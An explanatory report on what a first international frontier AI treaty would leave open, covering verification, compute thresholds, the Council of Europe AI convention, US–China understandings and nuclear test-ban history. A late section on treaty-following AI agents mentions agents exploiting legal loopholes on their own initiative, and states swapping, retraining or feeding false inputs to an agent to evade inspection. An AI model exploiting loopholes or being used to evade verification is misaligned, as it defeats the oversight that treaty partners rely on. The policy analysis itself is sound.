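# What a first international AI treaty leaves open: verification, enforcement and states outside it

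## What a first AI treaty contains and what it tends to omit

States have concluded treaties on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, and in the past few years scientists, company heads and some governments have argued for one on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of December 2026, the Council of Europe has a convention on AI and human rights, and the United States and China have reached some narrow understandings, but no treaty limits how anyone builds frontier systems or lets states check how others build them.

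If negotiators produce a first AI treaty, it will probably resemble most first treaties on a subject, with a preamble on risks and benefits, a statement of purpose, some definitions and general duties, a body that meets regularly, and closing clauses on signature and entry into force. Such treaties tend to omit the harder matters, which largely determine whether they change anything. These include verification (how parties check that others are keeping the rules), enforcement (what parties may or must do once they find a breach) and the treatment of states that stay outside.

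### How a treaty comes to bind

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First, its representative signs the text, which makes the state a signatory. Later, the state ratifies the treaty by completing whatever its constitution requires and formally confirming its consent to the other states. In the United States, treaties in the constitutional sense require the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Signing alone only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to ratify. This rule is in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most of the rules on treaties.

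Ratification binds no state until the treaty enters into force, and the treaty's text sets the condition for that. If a frontier AI treaty required any twenty ratifications, it could enter into force among twenty states with no leading AI developer between them. If it required ratification by the United States and China by name, either could prevent it from binding anyone by not ratifying. Once the treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it are parties. All other states are non-parties, including those that signed but never ratified.

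Drafters who cannot agree on specific duties often start with a framework convention, which sets aims, institutions and procedures, and leave the duties to later agreements under it, called protocols. Each protocol needs its own ratifications, so a state can belong to the framework and decline every protocol. The ozone treaties of the 1980s used this approach successfully, but a framework convention does not guarantee that protocols will follow.

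The Vienna Convention also supplies default rules for points a treaty doesn't address. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any duty in writing. The parties to an AI treaty therefore could not forbid a non-party from training a model, but they could change their own conduct towards it, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. A treaty rule can also bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, which Article 38 leaves open, but custom usually forms slowly.

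Article 60 deals with a material breach, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured side may suspend the treaty or end it, in whole or in part. With more parties the options multiply:

- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator alone or among everyone.
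- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any other party suspend a treaty when one state's material breach radically changes the position of every party. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a limit on AI training would plausibly qualify, since one state that carries on while the rest hold back changes the situation for all of them. But Article 60 only allows states to suspend or terminate the treaty, and provides no fines or inspections. If one state breaks a limit on AI training, the default response is therefore that the others may stop observing it too. The general law of state responsibility also allows injured states to take proportionate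 countermeasures, but each does so based on its own reading of the facts and at its own legal risk.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give twelve months' notice. When a party wants to leave, the lack of an exit clause mostly leads to an argument about what the drafters intended.

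### Seven questions

The defaults are thin, then, and a basic text tends to leave seven questions open.

1. **Who must join?** A limit that misses a state with leading developers may only shift the work there, or hand that state the lead.
2. **What does the treaty cover, and who updates the definitions?** Wording that fits today's systems can miss next year's, and by default an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.
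3. **How do parties check compliance?** A government will hardly hold back its own developers for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.
4. **What follows a breach?** Detection deters little if the violator expects nothing to come of it.
5. **How do parties treat non-parties?** If outsiders keep full access to chips, markets and models, staying out can be the better bargain.
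6. **How does a state leave, and when do the limits end?** A quick exit lets a state prepare in secret and go, while a limit with neither an end date nor a review may scare states off joining.
7. **Who pays, and who benefits?** Inspections cost money, and a state with no frontier developers of its own needs some reason to help police other people's.

Membership is already in dispute. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that need not begin as a universal treaty body. Both took part in the UN's AI advisory body. They regard the United States and China as indispensable in the long run, but think waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, so a coalition of willing states should start without those two. Their agency would keep a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing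 and incident reporting, and help governments build up regulators, but it would not license every model. The argument is persuasive for tasks like these, because twenty governments can pool evidence whether or not the United States and China take part. It is much weaker for limits on training, which achieve little unless they apply where the training happens.

### Measuring computation

Many proposals try to settle both coverage and checking by measuring computation. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or extends its abilities. Its size is a number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total is a simple product:

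$$C = N \times R \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ the peak number of operations each can perform per second, $u$ the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and $t$ the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second in a number format common in training, and its capacity serves as a common unit, the "H100-equivalent". Ten thousand H100s at 40% of peak perform $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, so they would complete a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 29 days. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule requires developers to declare a run, accept monitoring of it, or not carry it out. For example, the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

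Computing power is an attractive target for verification because its use leaves physical traces. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, ranks it among the most promising points for verification because frontier developers cannot do without it. The brief describes two approaches that can work together, controlling the movement of AI hardware and redesigning chips to help with monitoring. Neither approach requires an inspector to understand what a model can do.

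A compute threshold, set in FLOP, is an imperfect proxy for dangerous ability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same computation or improve a model after the main training run. An article listed on the Institute for Law & AI's page *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a proxy and becomes useless or harmful as the technology changes. It discusses both "frontier AI" and compute thresholds as examples of such proxies. A number fixed in the body of a treaty would therefore start to become outdated as soon as the treaty was signed. If changing it takes a new round of ratifications, the treaty will probably be out of date for most of its life.

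### Why drafters leave the gaps

Some omissions reflect disagreement between states. States that want different things can still agree that AI should be safe and beneficial, and a treaty limited to that principle can satisfy all of them. With AI, states disagree even about whether international rules should exist.

Secrecy is another cause of omissions. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not running a forbidden training run may also learn who its customers are, how its security works and how its owner designs models. Armed forces and intelligence services can use the same chips. Diplomats often deal with this by limiting a text to civilian uses. Russia's draft UN resolution of November 2026 did so, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. This does little harm in a statement of principle, but in a treaty with limits it would create a large loophole, since a government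 could relabel a training run as military.

Technical uncertainty also limits what a first treaty can contain. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They have direct knowledge of how labs train models, so their admission carries weight. Drafters can't write a detailed inspection clause for instruments that don't exist yet, but they could commit the parties to building them by a set date.

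Finally, drafters want many states to join, and every demanding clause deters some. When the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also proposed systems for evaluating frontier models and for verification. A rule that every government can accept is often one that few intended to break, but it may still be worth having because states can cite it when a government breaks it.

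Of these causes, technical uncertainty best justifies delay, because research can reduce it. Delay does not similarly help settle a dispute over who decides, and may make it worse once some states have built a lead they do not want to bargain away.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations mentioned it.

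The closest to a joint request for a treaty body is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September. In it, 22 leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds. The leaders come from twenty states and the European Commission, and include both Finland's president and its prime minister.

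"Enable" is a modest verb, since an institution could enable verification by publishing methods and never send out an inspector. The statement does not address breaches, non-parties or withdrawal, and it touches on who benefits only in a plea not to widen the gap in access to AI. As the Hindustan Times (2026) points out, it is not binding and specifies no thresholds. However, it is a one-page appeal, not a draft treaty, and may have been meant to go no further. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who signed it, spoke of the need to "bring more countries along", as reported in CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

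The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. France's absence seems unlikely to reflect hostility, since its foreign minister chaired the Security Council meeting two days later, the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The absence of the United States and China matters more because they lead the field.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", the word President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Kratsios welcomed international dialogue so long as it did not lead to global governance, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. American objections extend well beyond binding rules. In February 2026 the General Assembly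 voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to a United Nations release. Washington also voted against a resolution on military AI that resembled one it had supported in 2024, and warned of a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A bargain between governments remains possible, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, but this administration is very unlikely to consent to an agency with powers of its own.

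China takes nearly the opposite position in public. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Council meeting that the world needs a consensus-based global governance system as soon as possible, and accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority. The foreign ministry calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, in a statement reported in Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. China also wants to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ през 2026* (2026).

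According to CNews, Fu's list covers technical standards, better regulation and emergency response, which does not amount to a promise to admit inspectors. "Based on consensus" also implies that any major state can block what it dislikes. In November, Fu warned against technological barriers and an inflated idea of national security, El Balad's *الصين* reports. This suggests that China would resist a treaty that used chip controls to press outsiders into joining.

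The late-November vote shows how little one can learn from a UN vote count about what an AI treaty would contain or omit. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved Russia's draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from the UN press release, and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) also uses them; Kommersant and other Russian outlets gave 42 abstentions. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together over non-military AI and addresses support for the scientific panel and for a global dialogue among states. Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

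The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. Norway also voted against. The leaders of Norway, Canada, Australia and Ireland had all signed the September call, and only two states had opposed the scientific panel in February, so the 57 votes against seem to reflect objections to this draft more than to international AI rules. The 79 votes in favour don't show how many states want verification either, since a state could support the draft without accepting any checks on its own developers. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next round of the dialogue, a concern closer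 to the seventh question.

The draft is due before the full General Assembly in December 2026. Even if the Assembly adopts it, a resolution of this kind is a recommendation and does not make any state party to a treaty.

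## The AI agreements that exist

Two sets of commitments come closer to a treaty on frontier AI than the UN resolutions of 2026. The Council of Europe's 36-article convention will legally bind its parties once enough states ratify it. The United States and China, the two states that lead the field, reached several understandings in the autumn of 2026, but these rest on a fact sheet, brief official confirmations and a television interview.

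### Whom the Council of Europe convention covers

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted a framework convention to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Eleven states from outside the Council, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, helped negotiate the text, but China did not take part. The Council had invited interested states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

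The drafters borrowed their definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, so it includes a welfare office's scoring software as well as a frontier model. The drafters wanted wording abstract enough to outlast changes in the technology, and it probably will, because no duty in the convention depends on how capable a system is or how much computation went into it. A treaty with a compute threshold would be more likely to become outdated.

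Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) applies the duties in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The rule is looser for other private companies, including most frontier developers. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from their activities, but it may either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice and may change it at any time. The explanatory report stresses that this duty is binding, but it also accepts administrative and voluntary measures as ways to meet it. A government could therefore rely on its AI companies' promises and still argue that it complies.

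The few existing declarations already differ on how to cover private companies, according to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

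*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the unclear duties for companies threaten legal certainty, a more serious problem because companies do so much of the work on AI. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treatment of public and private users to where the convention was negotiated. Human rights law developed largely as a restraint on governments, so a human rights organisation will tend to start with what public authorities do. The drafters expect parties that exempt companies for now to change their approach as their own regulation evolves, but the text sets no date.

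### What it leaves out, and why

Article 3 also narrows the scope in three ways:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.
- Matters relating to national defence fall outside the convention altogether.
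- The convention does not apply to research and development on systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

An Opinio Juris post calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", but it quotes the clause as covering "national interests", which is broader than the treaty's wording. *The AI Convention*, in the trade publication SecurityWeek, describes such exclusions as the usual compromise needed to satisfy many nations at once.

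The drafters say they took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council's own Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. The explanatory report stresses that the national security exemption applies only in so far as an activity relates to protecting national security. The convention still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers "dual use" systems to the extent that they are intended for purposes other than protecting national security.

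As written, the security clause falls short of a blanket exemption, but in practice each government judges its own security interests, and the convention gives no outside body the power to review that judgement. A test based on intended use also works badly for general-purpose models, because the same training run can produce a model used by both a translation service and an intelligence agency.

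The research exclusion may matter even more for frontier AI, because a model is trained before anyone releases it. The drafters intended that released systems should in principle comply with the convention, even in their design and development. But the duties might never apply to a model that was stolen before release or that its developer used only inside the company. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so lawyers could argue about whether internal use counts. Despite the exclusion, parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research.

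### Duties without inspectors

Most of the convention's duties begin with the phrase "adopt or maintain measures". The drafters chose this wording so that parties could use existing laws to comply, and they state that the convention creates no new human rights. Its principles cover dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and each party implements them in a way that suits its own legal system.

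Some of the articles are more concrete. Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to help decide who receives a welfare payment, and the system significantly affects people's rights. The state must ensure that the agency documents relevant information about the system, and that anyone refused a payment can learn enough to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. Under Article 15, people should also know, where appropriate, when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 16 requires measures to identify and reduce risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

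These rules suit harms caused by a decision about a person, but they suit frontier risks less well. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims have no decision to contest. A party could read Article 16 broadly, since a mass-casualty attack plainly affects the right to life, and require developers to test for dangerous abilities. Another could read it narrowly without an obvious breach. The convention has no category for the most capable models, no compute threshold and no requirement to declare training runs.

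Under the convention, the parties mainly check compliance themselves. Each must report to the Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives, within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that. The Conference decides the format of the reports, discusses problems, makes recommendations on interpretation and can help settle disputes amicably. Each party must also set up or designate an independent domestic oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources it needs, which could be valuable in a state with weak regulators. However, the convention does not allow international inspectors to enter a laboratory or data centre, test a model or demand a developer's records.

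The convention provides no sanctions for breaking its rules on AI. Under Article 29, parties that disagree must negotiate or use "any other peaceful means of their choice", so neither can take the other to court under the convention without the other's consent. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe after seriously violating the Council's Statute, and similar measures can apply to a non-member. In both cases, the state must have acted against the Council's founding principles, regardless of how it has handled AI.

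The follow-up rules in the Vilnius text are less strange in a human rights treaty than they would be in an arms treaty. When a government uses an unfair scoring system on its own population, other governments lose little by continuing to protect theirs. People in the Council of Europe's member states can also still take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights. But if a treaty limited frontier training, cheating by one party would hurt the rest. Drafters who copied the Vilnius rules into such a treaty would be using a system designed for a milder problem.

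### Joining, changing and leaving

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026: 15 member states, five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. No EU member state has signed in its own name.

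Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Dutch database listed no other ratification in October 2026. The convention is therefore not in force, more than two years after it opened for signature. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, it could not bind anyone before 1 April 2027.

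The condition for entry into force does not require any particular state to ratify. The EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed, and ratification by the last four would be enough. The convention could therefore enter into force easily, whether or not the leading developers' home states take part. The United States signed on the opening day, under President Biden, but the current administration's hostility to international AI rules makes ratification very unlikely.

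Like any state that took no part in the negotiations, China could join the convention only by invitation, after it is in force. The invitation requires the unanimous consent of the parties, so any one of them could keep China out. This rule is defensible for a treaty meant to express shared values, but it would be a poor one for a treaty meant to slow an AI race, because a single small state could exclude a main competitor.

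The convention puts little pressure on states that stay outside it. It encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with its terms and eventually join, and to include them in exchanges of information where appropriate. It does not restrict trade with them or deny them technology. A non-member of the Council that joins must contribute to the cost of the Conference.

Once the convention is in force, an amendment will need approval from the Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every party, so a single state can block it. States that wanted rules on frontier models could instead write a protocol that binds only themselves, because the preamble describes the convention as a framework that "further instruments" may supplement. A party may withdraw at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect after about three to four months, compared with the Vienna Convention's default of twelve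 months.

A reservation is a statement by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. The text permits only one, for federal states whose regions hold some of the relevant powers, but the choice over private companies and the exclusions in Article 3 already give governments much of the freedom they might have sought through reservations.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The United States and China have no comparable text between them. Their most substantial written statement on AI is a White House fact sheet from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits",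 with the next exchange due "by November 2026". They also agreed to establish a communication channel for "SI incidents".

Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that by the next day both governments had confirmed the incident channel and an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. But the fact sheet is one government's account of the meeting, and the two presidents did not sign it as a treaty.

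Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the fact sheet uses it for AI in general. An "SI incident" could therefore be a rogue frontier model or a faulty chatbot. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

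A crisis line can be useful without a precise list of emergencies. The written agreement for the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 specified its cables and equipment but left the leaders to judge when to use it. If an AI agent running in one country attacked a power grid in the other, a quick denial of intent over the line might prevent retaliation. But a line only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary.

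In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in writing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The published wording on the AI channel contains no such duty. One government could have a serious AI accident, keep quiet about it and still comply with everything in the fact sheet.

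The deadline for the dialogue is equally vague. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' expected meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November. They did meet there, but the wording on the dialogue specifies no participants, agenda or level of official, so an outsider has little basis for deciding whether a conversation between presidents counts as the promised exchange.

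### What officials said after Shenzhen

The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting is a pledge about military AI. The public account of it comes only from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told the television channel CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China, that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to the US broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

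Bessent described the pledge in more than one way, according to quotations in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the same sentence spoke of AI not being autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

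These would be three different rules. Requiring human involvement in any military decision would cover a drone's choice of target and perhaps the routing of supplies. A ban on autonomy in major actions would allow it in minor ones, but apply throughout a major one. The rule on launching an operation could be satisfied by a single order at the start, after which AI systems might select thousands of targets by themselves. Bessent was speaking in an interview and may have meant the same thing each time, but the ambiguity is a good reason to put such a pledge in writing.

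"Major" needs a definition too. A missile strike on an aircraft carrier surely qualifies, but a blockade, a cyberattack on a port or the downing of an unmanned aircraft might not. States could draw the line by expected casualties, the type of weapon or the rank of the officer who must approve the operation, and the choice would change which operations the agreement covers.

"Involved" may be the harder word to define. It covers an officer who studies the evidence and then orders a strike, an officer who has ten seconds to veto a machine's recommendation, and arguably an officer who set the machine's instructions a week earlier. Navies would resist a strict definition, because some defensive weapons on warships have long had automatic modes for when incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.

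Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the aim of the pledge but told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless states define which decisions humans must make. Liao added that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than an adversary. Any army that values speed has the same temptation. A human who approves every machine recommendation would satisfy a loose version of the pledge.

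Outsiders could hardly check compliance with any version. Satellites can show that a missile was launched, but not whether a person or a program decided when to launch it. The same command system may allow either, depending on a software setting that operators can change in seconds. Governments could open their approval records, but these would reveal how their forces fight, and a state that had cheated could forge them. Inspectors at a headquarters would see peacetime procedures, which might be abandoned within the first hour of a war. Training runs leave physical traces, which give verifiers more evidence to examine.

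Bessent's remarks are better evidence of a political understanding than of a binding agreement, which requires an intention to be bound that the remarks do not show. Either government could reinterpret such an understanding without formally withdrawing. The lack of a document does not settle whether the pledge binds, because Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers written agreements, leaves open that an oral agreement between states can have legal force.

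Diplomats can still cite such an understanding, and an officer who objects to an autonomous attack system can point to the president's own position. The understanding also had a narrower precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The Shenzhen pledge covers far more ground but has a weaker written basis.

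Neither government presented the pledge as a limit on developing AI. Bessent said it would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. On 16 November, four days before the interview, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

One proposed answer to the checking problem is to design AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks without detailed supervision, to comply with treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that would generally obey the government that deployed them but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty.

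States would first agree on a text for the agents to follow, which the article calls an "AI-guiding treaty". Each state would then build or adapt its agents to treat that text as a limit on their instructions. When given an order, an agent would interpret the treaty and check the goal and its planned steps against it. If the goal or a step broke the treaty, the agent would refuse that part but could still do lawful work. The idea extends a technique AI companies already use, which is training models to follow written principles.

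The appeal is that restraining governments' AI agents could replace some monitoring of the governments themselves. Under an ordinary treaty, a state might have to reveal what it tells its military or intelligence agents to do. If other states could trust those agents to refuse unlawful orders, they would have less need to see the orders. The restraint proposed in the article is also meant to stop agents from exploiting legal loopholes, whether on a government's instructions or on their own initiative.

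*Treaty-Following AI* considers both the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation and special rules with an arbitral or judicial body for settling what an ambiguous clause means. It also favours treating an AI agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not escape responsibility for the agent's mistakes by blaming its software.

Under the scheme, an agent in a command system would apply the Shenzhen pledge by refusing to start a major operation until a human approved it. This would first require an agreed text that defines "major" and "involved". The political disagreement over those words would remain, but programming the agent may expose it earlier, since engineers and lawyers would need to test the agent on borderline cases that diplomats prefer to avoid.

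The main difficulty is proving to a rival that the agents are treaty-following. A state controls its own computers, so it could show inspectors a compliant agent and deploy another, retrain the compliant one after the inspectors left, or feed it false information, for example that a human had approved the strike. To rule this out, the rival would need to confirm which model runs on which machines, and what information reaches it, inside some of the government's most secret facilities. Verifying a government's software is not obviously easier than verifying its conduct.

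*Treaty-Following AI* presents its proposal as promising only if states and researchers overcome technical, legal and political hurdles. It focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work. The proposal could help a government that wants to comply with a treaty but doubts that every official or agent will. It does much less to reassure a government facing a rival that intends to cheat.

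### A gap between the two

The Vilnius convention will legally bind its parties to its terms, which cover duties, reporting, amendment and withdrawal. But it contains little on frontier risk, and neither of the leading powers, the US and China, is close to ratifying it. The US–China understandings touch on dangers that could start a war, but they create no clear legal duty for either country.

The agreements also barely overlap in what they cover. The convention leaves out national defence and lets parties leave out national security, while the Shenzhen pledge is entirely military. The incident channel might cover a civilian accident, but only after it has happened. A private company training an unreleased frontier model may therefore fall outside the convention's main duties and face no limit under the understandings. A rule on frontier AI would have to apply at this stage if governments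 wanted to prevent a dangerous system from existing, rather than manage its use.

Definitions and a duty to report incidents are among the easier missing parts to add, because China and the United States could put them into a short written agreement without revealing much about their models. Once the convention is in force, its parties could add a protocol on frontier systems, but without the United States and China the protocol would leave out much of the training of those systems. An agreement between the two countries could cover that training, but each government would need a reason to believe what the other declared. The convention offers no model for checking such declarations, because it does not require its parties to let one another inspect data centres.

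## Nuclear test bans: leaving out what could not be checked

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued for five years over whether a ban on nuclear testing should let inspectors onto each other's territory, a question the existing AI agreements do not address. In 1963 they agreed to ban only the tests they could detect from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union added a limit on the size of underground tests in 1974. A complete ban followed in 1996 and 179 states have ratified it, but it is still not in force.

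### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a ban on all nuclear tests, with an international body to carry out inspections if needed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing and began to negotiate, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003). The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

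Much of the argument was about how many inspections a year each side would accept on its territory. In August 1960 Moscow proposed three and Washington suggested 20, according to a chronology in TIME. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, then revived it after the Cuban missile crisis. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, while Moscow still offered two or three.

A misunderstanding made matters worse. After two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, Soviet officials believed that Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted the figure had been eight to ten. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the US government's papers, records that the conversations were informal and had no interpreter.

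Seismology could not settle how many inspections a test ban needed. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas an earthquake slides blocks of rock past each other, so the two produce different patterns of waves. The difference is clear in a large event, but in a small one recorded by a few distant stations it can disappear into the background noise. Khrushchev liked the idea of replacing inspectors with sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, replied that scientists knew too little about Soviet earthquakes for that.

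A simplified calculation shows what the inspections were worth. Suppose seismographs leave $M$ suspicious events in a year, of which $k$ are secret tests. Inspectors visit $q$ events at random and always recognise a test when they see one. Their chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{M-k}{q} \Big/ \binom{M}{q}$$

If one of 50 suspicious events in a year were a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 6% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten of the events were secret tests because the cheater needed that many, the chances of catching at least one would rise to about 50% and 81%. These inputs are invented, and real inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites first. Still, the value of an inspection depends on how many events remain unexplained and how many tests a cheater needs. Even a government that knew both figures would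 have to decide how much risk to accept. A War on the Rocks article that applies the episode to monitoring AI training runs calls both three and seven political judgements about uncertainty.

The gap looked small enough for a compromise. The Harvard Crimson argued at the time that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that few were necessary. The newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* said that in April 1963 the American and British ambassadors offered about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

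But the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and on 15 July Khrushchev refused to allow even one. Kimball and Boese recount that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat the mice but leave the bacon. A compromise on five inspections would probably have failed at that meeting. Moscow objected to any foreign inspectors on its soil, which the haggling over numbers had partly hidden.

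### A treaty in ten days

In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, partly because it would need no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected it, but in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The negotiators finished the text in ten days.

Western governments had feared that a treaty without strict controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST (2016), an American oral-history association. Narrowing the ban largely avoided this problem. An open-air test spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can sample far from the site, and satellites can look for the flash. Each party could therefore rely on its own monitoring from outside, known as national technical means, and the treaty has no inspection clause.

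The treaty needed ratification only by the three states that wrote it. It entered into force on 10 October 1963, just over two months after they signed it.

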